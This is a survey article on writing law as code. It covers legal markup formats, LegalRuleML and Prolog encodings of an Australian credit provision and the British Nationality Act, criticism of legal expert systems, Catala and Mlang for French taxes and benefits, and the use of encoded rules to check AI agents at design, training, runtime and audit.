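# Law as code: computational models of legal rules and their use in governing AI systems

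## What it means to write law as code

Law as code means writing legal rules in a form that a computer can execute, so that a program can work out what the rules require when given the facts. Each year, for example, millions of Americans enter their wages and deductions into TurboTax, which applies the tax rules and fills in their returns. In *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (2021), the Stanford computer scientist Michael Genesereth gives TurboTax as an example of computational law, which he defines as the branch of legal informatics "concerned with the automation of legal reasoning". He is most interested in compliance programs, which assess whether conduct meets the rules, help people to meet them, or enforce them. The rules can also come from outside a legislature, as with a university's degree requirements or the terms of an insurance policy.

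A New Zealand government team coined the phrase "rules as code", which covers any effort to write official rules, including internal policies, in languages that computers can use. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* (2020) traces the need for this to governments publishing rules as text. Every bank, software firm and public agency that uses those rules in its software has to translate them into code separately, at its own cost and with its own mistakes. An official coded version would make these separate translations unnecessary.

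In a July 2026 consultation, the OECD used "law as code" as a narrower term, covering only law in force that the state authorises in executable form and shares as public infrastructure, with explicit links back to the legal text. The legal text remains binding, and the encoded version does not decide individual cases. Where the law gives an official discretion, the code must show that discretion rather than turn it into a fixed rule. TurboTax does not meet this definition, however accurate its calculations are, because no state has authorised its reading of the tax code. An encoding is any particular translation of a legal text into executable rules, whether or not it is authorised.

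Writing law as code differs from what people usually mean by "code is law", a slogan that the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made famous around 2000. Lessig's point was that software regulates people whether or not a legislature has acted. Software that stops a film from playing outside one region restrains the film's owner much as a statute might, except that the owner cannot contest it. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, the legal scholar Laurence Diver distinguishes two kinds of force. A legal rule takes effect when somebody interprets it in a context, and others can contest that interpretation, whereas self-executing code takes effect without anyone interpreting it. Diver places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and worries that encoded law can move toward the self-executing end. For example, a benefits calculator begins to regulate people if officials treat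 its output as the law even when the output is wrong.

### One provision at three levels

Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 is short enough to follow from text to program. It prohibits anyone from engaging in a credit activity without a licence authorising them to do so. The civil penalty is 2,000 penalty units (a unit is a fixed sum of money), and the criminal penalty is 200 units, two years in prison, or both.

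At the lowest level, an editor marks up the text. The usual format is Akoma Ntoso, whose name means "linked hearts" in the Akan language of West Africa. It is a vocabulary of XML, a notation that wraps pieces of text in named tags. In simplified form, section 29 looks like this:

```
<section eId="sec_29">
  <num>29</num>
  <heading>Prohibition on engaging in credit activities
           without a licence</heading>
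  <content><p>A person must not engage in ...</p></content>
</section>
```

With such tags and data on dates and amendments, software can fetch section 29 as it stood on a given day or follow a cross-reference to another Act. The format keeps the legislator's text separate from the editor's additions, so the wording stays as parliament enacted it. COHUBICOL's *Akoma Ntoso* page lists this separation among the format's design choices. Diver has few objections at this level, though he points out that even the date a provision came into force is a legal fact that an editor can get wrong.

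The standards body OASIS approved the first version of the format in 2018. Version 2.0 became an OASIS standard in October 2026, according to its co-editor Grant Vergottini. Its many additions include a fuller structure for definitions, and OASIS's *Public Review Open* (2026) calls the changes refinement and not a redesign. Even the best tagging cannot let a computer determine whether a particular mortgage broker is breaking the law, because the software still treats the sentence inside the tags as a string of characters.

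The next level up captures the logic. LegalRuleML, another XML format, exists for this purpose, and OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) uses section 29 as a worked example. Stripped of its tags, the core of the model is two rules and a ranking:

```
ps1:  Person(x)      =>  [FORBIDDEN] EngageCreditActivity(x)
ps2:  HasLicence(x)  =>  [PERMITTED] EngageCreditActivity(x)
ps2 > ps1
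```

One rule bans everyone, another permits anyone with a licence, and the permission overrides the ban where they conflict. Further statements attach the penalties to the ban. A separate block links the rules to the section they come from, so whoever maintains the model knows which rules to revisit when parliament amends that section. These links can use Akoma Ntoso identifiers, which connect the rules to the marked-up legal text.

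Even this small model departs from the Act. The Act requires a licence that authorises the specific activity, but any licence satisfies `HasLicence(x)`, so a person licensed for one kind of credit activity would have permission for every kind. The model also gets the criminal penalty wrong. OASIS models it as an ordered list, and by OASIS's definition an item in such a list takes effect only when the person has violated all the items before it. Prison would then follow only if the person failed to pay the fine, whereas the Act allows either penalty or both. OASIS meant the example to demonstrate a notation, so the errors did no harm. But such errors should worry anyone who relies on encoded law, because the encoding looks right and runs without raising an error, yet states a different rule.

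LegalRuleML stores rules and carries them between systems; it needs a separate program to draw conclusions from them. At the top level the rules themselves execute. One line is enough for the ban, this time with the link between licence and activity restored:

```
breach(P, A)  if  credit_activity(A) and engages(P, A)
                  and not licensed(P, A)
```

Suppose Anna arranges home loans, arranging home loans is a credit activity, and her licence does not cover it. The program returns a breach. The OECD's 2020 primer calls a format machine-readable if a computer can process it and machine-consumable if a computer can act on it, and only machine-consumable rules count as law as code.

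Programmers could write the same check in an ordinary language such as Java, which more people know. Genesereth prefers logic because one set of rules can serve several purposes. His example is a company rule that managers may not share an office with their subordinates. If John manages Ken and both sit in office 22, a reasoning program finds the violation. It can also use the same rule to propose room assignments that avoid the problem, and it can show how it reached either answer. Conventional software would need separate code for each of these tasks.

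### Conditions, exceptions, definitions and facts

Legal theorists often write a rule as "if A₁, ..., Aₙ then C", where the As are conditions and C is the legal effect. When the conditions are met, the effect follows unless an exception applies, whereas in textbook logic it would always follow. Logicians call such a rule defeasible. Section 29, for example, sets a general ban that a licence can lift. Somebody has to rank competing rules, and the principles for ranking them can also conflict. A specific rule normally overrides a general one, but OASIS notes that a detailed council regulation might not override a broad constitutional norm. Designers of legal programming languages, including the French language Catala, have put much of their effort into handling exceptions.

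The ban on unlicensed credit is a regulative rule because it governs conduct. The Act also has to define "credit activity", and a rule that does this is constitutive. OASIS, which calls regulative rules "prescriptive", separates the two by their conclusions. A regulative rule ends in an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and a constitutive rule never does. Nobody can violate a definition, but if an encoder gets one wrong, the mistake spreads to every ban and duty that uses the defined term.

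Facts about a particular person, such as whether Anna holds a certain licence, belong in a register, a database or the answers she types into a form. Keeping them out of the rules allows the same rules to be used for the next person. The separation is imperfect, because a program can look up whether Anna has a licence but also treats some legal questions as inputs, such as whether she engaged in a credit activity when she introduced her cousin to a lender last Tuesday.

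### Open texture

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this difficulty with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a skateboard. Genesereth adds a baby stroller, a horse, and a helicopter that hovers ten feet above the grass. Lawyers call this property open texture, meaning that neither the text nor a dictionary settles how the rule's words apply to new cases. Some open texture comes from inventions that the drafters could not foresee, and some is deliberate, because politicians who cannot agree on a precise rule can often agree on a vague one and leave the details to regulators and courts.

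An encoder who meets such a word can define it, but that means making some law. Encoders usually ask the user instead, which is honest but leaves the hardest part of the case to the person who may know least about the law. Soh suggests in *Computational Law in the Digital Age* that a machine-learning model could estimate an answer from past cases, as a stopgap while lawyers deliberate.

Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Diver argues that the freedom to disagree about what a rule means is part of how law protects people, and that encoding the meaning removes this freedom before any argument has started. Soh answers that encoded law, like a map, can be useful without reproducing everything it represents. Genesereth compares it to Newtonian mechanics, which is wrong but works in 99.99% of daily life, and leaves the remaining cases to the courts. This comparison is too generous,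 because physicists know beforehand where Newton's equations fail, while someone using a compliance program may not know that their case is an exception. Nobody has measured the 99.99% either. The OECD's 2020 primer makes a stronger argument that digital administration turns rules into precise code anyway, so some programmer will resolve the vagueness whether or not anyone publishes the result. That is a good reason to publish such choices, but not to make more of them.

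A text can also be ambiguous in a simpler way, when it has several readings that can each be written in logic. OASIS gives the example of an Italian dispute over a benefit for freelancers. The law set the benefit at a share of the income "earned and reported for tax purposes" in the second year before the application, but Italians reported each year's income in the following year. Read literally, the law counts only income earned and reported in the same year, so no income qualifies and nobody receives the benefit. For an application in 1998, the freelancer wanted the calculation to use income earned in 1996, while the employer wanted it to use income reported in 1996, which was earned in 1995. The judge sided with the freelancer. LegalRuleML can represent all three readings as mutually exclusive alternatives and record who proposed each one and which one the court chose.

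### Translating a finished law, or drafting text and code together

Anyone who encodes the Italian rule today has to choose a reading of the sentence as it stands. Most encoding projects work this way, because they translate existing law and whoever writes the code fills the gaps. The alternative is to write the text and the code together, so that writing each one helps correct the other while the bill is still a draft. If a drafter had run the benefit rule on a single invented income, the fault would have shown up before any freelancer had to go to court.

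The OECD's 2020 primer describes joint drafting as the more complete but less tested approach. Joint drafting is attractive because it closely matches code to text, section by section, a property researchers call isomorphism. According to an Austrian government project in the OECD's *Global AI Initiative Database*, the formal version should likewise ideally be written during law-making, to capture the intent exactly.

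Diver welcomes the modest form of this, in which software checks a draft for impossible conditions and dead cross-references and parliament still enacts ordinary text. He objects more as the code gains authority, and most strongly to a legislature enacting the code itself and having machines enforce it. A legislature also cannot fix in advance how courts will read its words, so an encoding that records exactly what the drafters intended may still be wrong about the law.

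### Where encoded rules meet an AI system

A rule model states what the law requires but does not make anything comply. In ordinary logic, if A is a constraint, "not A" is a contradiction and cannot occur. OASIS stresses that legal norms are different because "A is obligatory" and "not A" can both be true, and that combination is a violation. A model of law has to be able to represent violations in order to attach penalties to them. A computer could therefore store a flawless copy of section 29 and still arrange unlawful loans. Somebody has to connect the rules to how the system is built or how it acts, and can do so at four points: design, training, operation and later audit.

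Suppose a company builds an AI agent (a system that takes actions without a person approving each one) to arrange consumer loans in Australia. When designing the agent, its engineers can use the encoded rules to decide what it is able to do. For example, they might withhold access to the lender's application system until the company has a suitable licence on file. They might also run the rules on invented cases before release.

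Formal legal rules can be used to reward a model during training. Soh compares this to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad mathematics. Its problems were written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check a proof, so training could reward correct proofs automatically. Soh suggests that a formal legal language could serve the same purpose. The comparison holds for checking but is weaker for translation, because legal text leaves far more room than an olympiad problem for a formal version that misses the meaning. For example, a model rewarded under `HasLicence(x)` would learn that any licence is enough, even if the law requires a particular kind.

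In a runtime check, a separate program tests each action against the rules while the agent is operating. For software agents, a convenient place for this check is the tool call, the request that an agent sends to an outside program such as a booking or payment system. In a simpler example from Soh, a program compares the cases cited in a language model's legal answer with a list of real ones before a user sees the answer. Genesereth imagines a "cop in the backseat" of a car, a computer that advises the driver about speed limits and illegal U-turns or, in another version, reports each offence to the authorities. Both versions could use the same rules, with the result going to the driver in one and to the police in the other. In an AI agent, the same result could also block the action.

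In an audit, an investigator runs the rules over the agent's logs after the agent has acted. The investigator is not pressed for time and may have facts that no runtime check could have used, such as a licence suspension that the register was slow to record. But the borrower already has the loan, so only the penalty provisions of section 29 remain to be applied.

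## The British Nationality Act as a logic program

The British Nationality Act 1981, which sets out who is a British citizen, came into force in January 1983. A group at Imperial College London translated most of it into rules with the same form as the one-line executable version of section 29. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation that July and August with no expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result.

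Sadri's translation covered roughly 50 of the Act's 73 pages. The omissions were mostly amendments to other Acts, offences and some decisions at a minister's discretion. The translation had about 500 rules, too many for the group's microcomputers. By December 1983 the group had about 150 rules running on a machine with 128 kilobytes of memory, enough to cover the ways of acquiring citizenship. They estimated that 512 kilobytes would hold the whole Act, but had not tested this when they published.

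"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" gives several reasons for choosing this Act. The Act was controversial and created several new classes of citizenship, and formal definitions might help clarify the argument. It was also fairly self-contained, and so new that there was no case law on it. Vague phrases such as "good character" appear only in its details, while the main questions depend on dates, places and parents. Where a vague phrase mattered, the program assumed that the person satisfied it and added it to the answer as a condition, as in "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character."

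### Section 1(1), line by line

As first enacted, section 1(1) of the *British Nationality Act 1981* covers people born in the United Kingdom "after commencement", meaning on or after the day the Act took effect. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, their father or mother is a British citizen or is "settled" in the country, which roughly means living there with no time limit on the right to stay.

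The group used Prolog, a programming language whose name is short for "programming in logic". Its rules are Horn clauses, each of which has one conclusion that holds if all the listed conditions hold. In simplified notation, section 1(1) becomes:

```
1  acquires(X, D, "1(1)")   if  born_in_uk(X)
2                           and birth_date(X, D)
3                           and on_or_after(D, 1 January 1983)
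4                           and qualifying_parent(X, D)

5  qualifying_parent(X, D)  if  parent(P, X) and citizen_on(P, D)
6  qualifying_parent(X, D)  if  parent(P, X) and settled_on(P, D)

7  parent(P, X)             if  father(P, X)
8  parent(P, X)             if  mother(P, X)
```

The capital letters stand for any person or date. Line 1 states the legal effect, that X acquires citizenship on date D under section 1(1), and the first condition, that X was born in the United Kingdom. Line 2 finds the date of birth, and line 3 compares it with the date on which the Act took effect. Line 4 requires a parent who qualifies on the same date D, which captures the words "at the time of the birth". Lines 5 and 6 express the Act's "or" between citizen and settled as two separate rules, either of which is enough. Lines 7 and 8 state that fathers and mothers are parents, which the Act leaves implicit.

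One more rule connects acquiring citizenship with still having it on some later date T. The letter S stands for whichever section applied:

```
9  citizen_on(X, T)         if  alive_on(X, T)
                            and acquires(X, D, S)
                            and on_or_after(T, D)
                            and not lost_between(X, D, T)
```

The group's first version concluded only that X is a British citizen. Then they reached section 1(3), which gives some children who are not citizens under 1(1) or 1(2) a right to register, so the program had to record the section under which a person became a citizen. Section 47 caused more trouble because, under the Act as it then stood, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate when the parents married. A man could therefore become a child's father in law years after the birth, so every rule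 that mentioned a parent also needed a date. (Lines 7 and 8 ignore this.) Once the program had hundreds of rules, Sergot and colleagues found that it was largely a matter of luck whether a change was easy to make.

### Is Peter a British citizen?

The 1986 paper uses the example of Peter, an invented baby born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983. The user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program works backwards from the conclusion it has to prove. Line 9 concludes that a person is a citizen, so the program next tries to prove that line's conditions. One condition is that Peter acquired citizenship, which the program tries to prove using line 1. Line 1 depends on his date and place of birth. No rule supplies those facts, so APES, the software that handles the dialogue, asks the user for them.

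Next, the program prompts the user to identify Peter's father, since it has to establish a parent. If the user types "why", the screen shows the chain of rules behind the question: a father is a parent, a parent who was a citizen on 3 May 1983 qualifies, and having a qualifying parent would make Peter a citizen under section 1(1).

The father is William, born in 1952. The program has to prove that William is a citizen, so it goes back to line 9 with William in Peter's place. William was born before 1983, so he cannot be a citizen under section 1(1), but he can be one under section 11(1). That section gave British citizenship to people who, immediately before the Act took effect, were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies (an older status) and had the right to live in the United Kingdom. The user confirms both for 31 December 1982. The user then answers that Peter has never renounced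 his citizenship or lost it by official order, and the program reports that Peter is a British citizen under section 1(1).

Typing "how" then brings up the last rule the program used and the conditions it established, and the user can type "how" again for any of those conditions. This is much better than a bare yes or no, because somebody who doubts the answer can trace it to a particular rule or fact. The program's questioning was clumsier. It asked whether William was a foundling, although section 1(2) covers only infants found after the Act took effect, and he was already 30 by then. It checked conditions in the order they appeared in the rules, and the group had put little effort into arranging them.

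### When failure to prove counts as "no"

The word "not" in line 9 has a special meaning in Prolog. If the program cannot prove that Peter lost his citizenship, it treats him as not having lost it. Logicians call this negation as failure. It relies on a closed-world assumption, that anything the program cannot prove true is false. People make the same assumption when they read a railway timetable and conclude that no train runs at 3.15 because none is listed.

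Negation as failure works well for exceptions. Section 11(2) excludes some people from section 11(1), so the group made the main rule require that section 11(2) not exclude the person. Nobody then has to prove that no exception applies. (The Catala language instead gives exceptions priority over the general rule.) But the closed-world assumption is safe only if the program contains all the relevant law. If another statute also conferred citizenship and nobody had encoded it, the program would report people who qualified under it as non-citizens.

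Section 1(2), on newborn infants found abandoned in the United Kingdom, is harder. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law presumes that such a child was born there after commencement, to a parent who was a citizen or settled. A first attempt at a rule looks like this:

```
acquires(X, D, "1(2)")  if  found_abandoned_in_uk(X, D)
                        and on_or_after(D, 1 January 1983)
                        and not [ not born_in_uk_since_1983(X) ]
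                        and not [ not born_to_qualifying_parent(X) ]
```

The two uses of "not" in the double negatives mean different things, so they don't cancel out. The outer "not" means that something has not been shown. Negation as failure fits this well, because the Act specifies what follows when proof is missing. The inner "not" means that something is actually false, as when neither parent was a citizen or settled.

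Suppose a cleaner finds a newborn girl at a bus station in Leeds in March 1984, and nobody ever traces her parents. If the programmer uses negation as failure for both negations in the rule on abandoned infants, the program finds no qualifying parent, because it has no information about her parents, and concludes that she was not born to one. This counts as showing the contrary, so the rule fails and the program does not treat her as a citizen, although Parliament intended such children to be citizens.

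Sergot and colleagues replaced the inner negatives with positive facts. "Not born in the UK" became "born outside the UK", which the program can try and fail to prove in the ordinary way. For the parents, showing the contrary required an identified father and an identified mother, neither of whom qualified. If either parent is unknown, the contrary can't be shown, so the girl is a citizen. If both are known, the program has to establish that neither was a citizen or settled, and the Act was too large for the group to define every way of being neither. They had the program ask the user instead, which they admitted was not entirely satisfactory.

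A later discovery can also overturn the answer. If the police trace the girl's parents in 1990 and neither qualified, the program no longer concludes that she is a citizen. The Act has no provision for this, and the group thought that its drafters had not foreseen it. It is therefore unclear whether she loses her citizenship in 1990 or never had it. Running the program again gives the second answer, and a court might agree. The program also dates her citizenship from the day the cleaner found her, whereas the Act treats her as meeting section 1(1), which suggests the day of her birth. The group accepted this as an approximation because nobody was likely to know exactly when an abandoned infant was born.

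### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, a computer scientist who had moved to the law school at Queen's University Belfast, attacked the project in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986). He accused the group of having "a muddled view of the legal process". He argued that the words of a statute are only part of the law. Courts read the same words in different ways and recognise exceptions that the text does not mention, so a program built from the text alone applies clear rules that do not exist in practice.

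In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) added evidence from his research with John Morison on barristers. The barristers thought knowing procedure mattered more than knowing the rules. One who took licensing cases said that earlier decisions had defined every word of the statute, and that clients paid well to have the smallest points argued. Leith thought it ludicrous to imagine two sides in court, each waving a printout showing that it should win.

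Leith also accused the group of misunderstanding logic, but this criticism was weaker because he treated a counterfactual as an ordinary "if ... then". The counterfactuals in the 1986 paper are phrases in the Act such as "would have done so but for his having died". The group acknowledged that these were difficult. They had to work out which conditions the drafter had in mind and write separate rules for people who had died before the Act took effect.

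"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" (1986) had already partly answered Leith by stating that the work did not try to simulate legal reasoning, only to apply written rules mechanically to individual cases. But Leith could point to bolder claims. Robert Kowalski, the group member most closely identified with logic programming, had written in 1980 that predicate logic was the only language suitable for representing information.

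Kowalski replied in the *Guardian* in April 1987. *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (Kowalski and Sergot, 1990) later distinguished programs by how many readings of a text they contain. A program with a single fixed reading could help with the routine administration of complicated law. One with several, possibly conflicting readings would be better for advising citizens and testing proposed legislation. *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning* (Morris, 2020) similarly argued that an encoding represents an interpretation of the law rather than its correct meaning.

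This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting much of Leith's point. The program can derive what follows for Peter from one reading of the Act, but whether he is a citizen depends on officials and courts sharing that reading. For a child born in a London hospital to two British citizens they almost certainly will, so the program could still save a passport office a lot of work. Leith's barristers work on the cases where people disagree. The lack of court decisions also made the Act convenient to encode, but it was bound to be temporary. Parliament has since changed the text too. Section 1(1) of the current *British Nationality Act 1981* also covers births in a "qualifying territory" outside the United Kingdom, so the 1983 rule would miss some children who are now citizens by birth.

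### From Prolog to Logical English

The Imperial group later encoded part of the Immigration Act 1971, rules for government grants to industry and a company's pension regulations. Other European projects followed, including Esplex in Florence, which Tiscornia mentioned in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference* (1995). But by 2000, according to Leith, most researchers had dropped the term "legal expert system" for the more modest "decision support system". Kowalski himself wrote in 2001 that logic programming had failed to persuade programmers to give up conventional languages.

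Using such programs to test laws has lasted better. When the Imperial group showed their program to Home Office officials in January 1984, people who had worked on drafting the Act said it could help with drafting. Morris later encoded Canadian copyright rules in a newer logic language and generated a wide range of invented situations, to see which would produce the result that Canada's Supreme Court reached in a 2007 case about imported chocolate. The program found three, one of which matched the facts of the case. However, somebody drafting a new law would not know which result to look for, as Morris did.

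Kowalski has more recently worked on making logic programs easier to read. Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo (2021), in *Logical English for Legal Applications*, presented a language meant for readers with no training in computing or logic. In that style, section 1(1) might look like this:

```
a person acquires British citizenship on a date
if the person is born in the UK on the date
and the date is on or after commencement
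and an other person is a parent of the person
and the other person is a British citizen on the date
    or the other person is settled in the UK on the date.
```

The text reads as English but follows strict rules. The writer first declares templates, such as `*a person* is born in *a place* on *a date*`, with asterisks around the parts that can vary. "A person" introduces a variable, and "the person" refers back to it. The writer cannot use pronouns, because a word like "his" can be ambiguous. Software then converts each rule into a Prolog clause much like those above. It has no English dictionary and almost no grammar, so it treats an undefined word such as "settled" as a meaningless label.

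A lawyer who could not check the Prolog version might well spot a mistake in the Logical English version. But Kowalski and colleagues said that Logical English was difficult to write without good tools for editing and finding errors, which it lacked in 2021. They expected readable Logical English to remain hard to write even with such tools. Researchers have since tried the language on driving rules, and others have used language models to translate legal text into Prolog-style clauses.

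## French taxes and benefits in the Catala language

The Imperial group handled exceptions by adding a condition to the general rule. This works, but the programmer has to change the general rule whenever a later section qualifies it. Legislative drafters usually state the general rule once and write the exceptions separately, sometimes pages later. Catala, a programming language from the French computer science institute Inria, lets the code follow the same order. Its designers meant it for taxes, benefits and pensions, where much of the law amounts to a calculation.

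### General rule first, exceptions later

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) takes its example of the problem from section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts the profit on selling one's main home from income tax. Subsection (a) gives the exemption to sellers who owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b)(1) caps it at $250,000, and paragraph (b)(2) replaces "$250,000" with "$500,000" for certain married couples. Paragraph (b)(3) withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it in the past two years. Under (b)(4), a widowed seller gets the higher cap for two years after the death if the couple met the conditions for it just before the death, so the reader has to apply (b)(2) as of an earlier date.

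In an ordinary programming language, the first matching branch wins, so the special cases have to come first:

```
if   recently widowed and ...:   cap = 500,000
elif joint return and ...:       cap = 500,000
else:                            cap = 250,000
```

This reverses the order of the statute. A single branch may also combine wording from several paragraphs, which makes it hard for a lawyer to check against the text. If Congress adds an exception, the programmer has to work out which branches it affects. The order of the branches also determines which special rule takes precedence when two of them apply, even if nobody considered the question.

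Logic languages have a related difficulty, because expressing exceptions in them can require what Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, calls "cumbersome circumlocutions".

### How Catala evaluates a rule with exceptions

Catala builds on default logic, in which a rule holds unless something blocks it. The American tax scholar Sarah Lawsky had argued that a version with ranked rules, prioritized default logic, suits statutes best, and she advised the Catala team. The basic unit of the language is a default, which Merigoux and colleagues write roughly like this:

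```
< e1, ..., en | c :- v >
```

Here v is the value that the rule gives, c is the condition for giving it, and e1 to en are the exceptions. Each exception is itself a default, so it can have exceptions of its own. The program evaluates the exceptions first, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If no exception applies, the program checks c. If c is true, the result is v. If c is false, the result is empty, which means that this rule gives no answer.
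- If exactly one exception applies, the result is that exception's value, and the program does not check c.
- If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.

Consider an invented tax law with three articles. In lightly simplified Catala, the text and code might look like this:

```
Article 1. A household pays tax at 20% of its income.

    label general
    definition rate equals 20%

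Article 2. A household with an income below €15,000 pays 10%.

    exception general
    definition rate under condition income < €15,000
    consequence equals 10%

Article 3. A household with three or more children pays 15%.

    exception general
    definition rate under condition children >= 3
    consequence equals 15%
```

A childless couple with an income of €40,000 qualifies for neither exception, so they pay 20%, or €8,000. If they had three children, only article 3 would apply and they would pay €6,000.

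The Duvals have three children and an income of €12,000, so both exceptions apply. They would owe €1,200 under article 2 and €1,800 under article 3. Catala stops and shows where both definitions are in the code, without choosing between them. The chain of branches above would have applied whichever rate the programmer typed first. Stopping is better here because the three articles leave open which rate applies, and a programmer should not decide that.

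Suppose a lawyer then finds article 4, which states that article 3 does not apply to households covered by article 2. The programmer can express this by making article 2 an exception to article 3:

```
Article 2.
    exception large_family
    definition rate under condition income < €15,000
    consequence equals 10%

Article 3.
    label large_family
    exception general
    definition rate under condition children >= 3
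    consequence equals 15%
```

Each piece of code stays beside its own article, and the labels record the ranking. In the notation for defaults, the whole tax is now:

```
< < < | income < 15,000 :- 10% > | children >= 3 :- 15% > | true :- 20% >
```

The program evaluates the innermost default first. The Duvals' income is below €15,000, so that default gives 10%. It is the only exception to article 3, so article 3's default also gives 10%. Article 3 is in turn the only exception to the general rule, so the 10% rate applies and the Duvals owe €1,200.

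A couple with the same income but only one child also pays 10%. They don't meet article 3's condition, but the program never checks it because article 2, an exception to article 3, has already set the rate. If the program did check it, ranking article 2 above article 3 would accidentally limit the low-income rate to large families.

Catala's protection has two gaps. The compiler, which turns the source code into a runnable program, accepts the first version of the tax without an error. The conflict appears only when somebody runs the program on a family like the Duvals, so the team has to think of such families when writing tests. Catala also cannot check whether a stated priority is correct. If the programmer had ranked the articles the other way round, the program would bill the Duvals €1,800 without any warning.

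The programmer has to fix all priorities in advance. Merigoux and colleagues first tried a more general design that let the program work out priorities as it ran, but they found it nearly impossible to explain. They dropped it because none of the American and French statutes they had studied needed it. The lawyer therefore has to apply principles such as "the specific rule overrides the general one" before anyone writes the code.

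### A lawyer and a programmer at one screen

The invented tax law places code directly under each article, a layout called literate programming. A Catala file contains the legal text itself, whereas LegalRuleML links rules to their sources through identifiers.

At French agencies, lawyers usually write a detailed specification in French, and programmers turn it into code, often without ever looking at the statute. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers at one large administration and found that the specification was often ambiguous, so the programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it meant. Tight budgets also limited how many test cases the lawyers could write. The Catala team recommends pair programming instead, with a programmer writing the code while a lawyer explains the legal text and reviews each line. They do not expect lawyers to write Catala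 themselves.

Working this way raises questions that an ordinary reader overlooks. Section 121 requires "2 years or more" of ownership and use. Because years differ in length, Catala has no built-in conversion from years to days, and the pair had to choose one. They followed a Treasury regulation that counts 365 days to a year, so the Catala code requires 730 days. The pair also had to state explicitly that the two years of ownership and the two years of living in the home need not overlap.

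The work is slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of section 121, though that included the most heavily used exceptions. A lawyer on the project considered the section one of the hardest in the tax code. Merigoux and colleagues concluded that a small team could encode the whole Internal Revenue Code in a few years, which is a bold extrapolation from eight hours of work on part of one section.

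They also tested whether lawyers could read the result. Eighteen French law students with no programming experience heard a short introduction to the project and to section 121, then had ten minutes to read the code. The researchers had planted a bug by reversing a "less than or equal" sign. After another 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Only two of those seven had spotted the bug, so the other five vouched for faulty code. Merigoux and colleagues found the result "very encouraging" after two hours' exposure to the language. But lawyers who can follow code can still miss its mistakes, so their review needs worked examples as well.

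Catala offers firmer assurance about compilation, which happens after the pair has finished. The compiler translates defaults into constructs that ordinary programming languages have, and the team used F*, a tool for computer-checked proofs, to prove that this step preserves the results. The proof covers the core of the language and does not show whether the pair understood the statute.

### Reproducing the income tax

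Some of the same researchers had earlier worked on the French income tax, starting from the government's software rather than the law. The tax authority, the DGFiP, calculates the tax with rules written in M, a language it designed in 1990. The DGFiP's compiler turns about 90,000 lines of M into 535,000 lines of the general-purpose language C. By 1995 the DGFiP needed to run the calculation several times for one household, for example to compare tax years. It no longer had the expertise to extend M, so it wrote the extra steps directly in C. This hand-written code grew to 35,000 lines, and the DGFiP withheld it from the public for fear of security problems. As a result, taxpayers could read most of the rules but could not reproduce their own tax bills.

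*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes Mlang, a replacement for the compiler used by the French tax authority, the DGFiP. Mlang keeps the DGFiP's rules in the M language, replaces its unpublished C code with code in a small new language, M++, and can translate the whole calculation into C or Python.

The researchers first had to work out what M programs do, which took more than a year. One difficulty was that M gives a special undefined value to boxes that a taxpayer leaves blank. This value becomes zero if the program adds zero to it but stays undefined if the program multiplies it by something, so tax rules throughout the system contain a seemingly pointless "+ 0". M also has its own way of rounding. The researchers began by entering invented households into the government's online simulator and comparing the results with their own. Later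 the DGFiP let them read the compiler's source code in its offices, on condition that they took nothing away.

For the 2018 version of the tax, Mlang gave the expected result in all 476 usable cases that the researchers extracted from tests handwritten by the DGFiP's lawyers. It also agreed with the old system on 1,267 cases the researchers made by randomly altering these, but the new cases were too similar to the originals to test much more. The DGFiP had shared only part of its test suite, leaving out the cases where it adjusts a tax bill after an audit. By September 2022, Mlang passed all the DGFiP's private tests for incomes from 2018 to 2021, though its developers still offered no legal guarantee of its results.

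This is strong evidence that Mlang reproduces the government's calculation, but not that the calculation follows the Tax Code. If an official misread a provision when writing the M rules, Mlang will reproduce the mistake. It should do so for a taxpayer who wants to know where a figure on a bill came from, because the DGFiP's result is the one with legal force. Checking the rules against the law requires somebody to start from the text of the law.

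### Encoding benefits from the text

The Catala team started from the legal text to write a program for family benefits, the monthly payments that France makes to households with dependent children. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program counts the children who qualify, sets a base amount that depends on income and location, adjusts it for shared custody, and then applies special rules for children at the age limit and incomes just above a threshold. It is about 1,500 lines long, including the legal text.

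Merigoux and colleagues ran test households through their program and the official online simulator, and found no differences. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they could not compare those cases. They turned to the simulator's source code, which is public as part of a project called OpenFisca, and found that the programmers had missed a rule in article L755-12. The rule exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap on family benefits. OpenFisca applied the cap to these families until the team reported the mistake and the developers fixed it.

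The test households had not exposed the missing rule. The researchers found it by closely comparing OpenFisca with their own program, which they had written by working through the Code article by article. Two programs can give the same results for every household tested and still implement the law differently, so Mlang's perfect score also calls for caution.

The text of a law sometimes leaves a calculation open to interpretation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that researchers in later Catala work on French housing benefits found interpretive "micro-choices" through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing outputs. The length of a year in section 121 is the same kind of choice, but a regulation had settled it. Without such a regulation, encoders may pick different answers. A program can match the official figure without revealing such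 a choice, because the official software may have made the same one.

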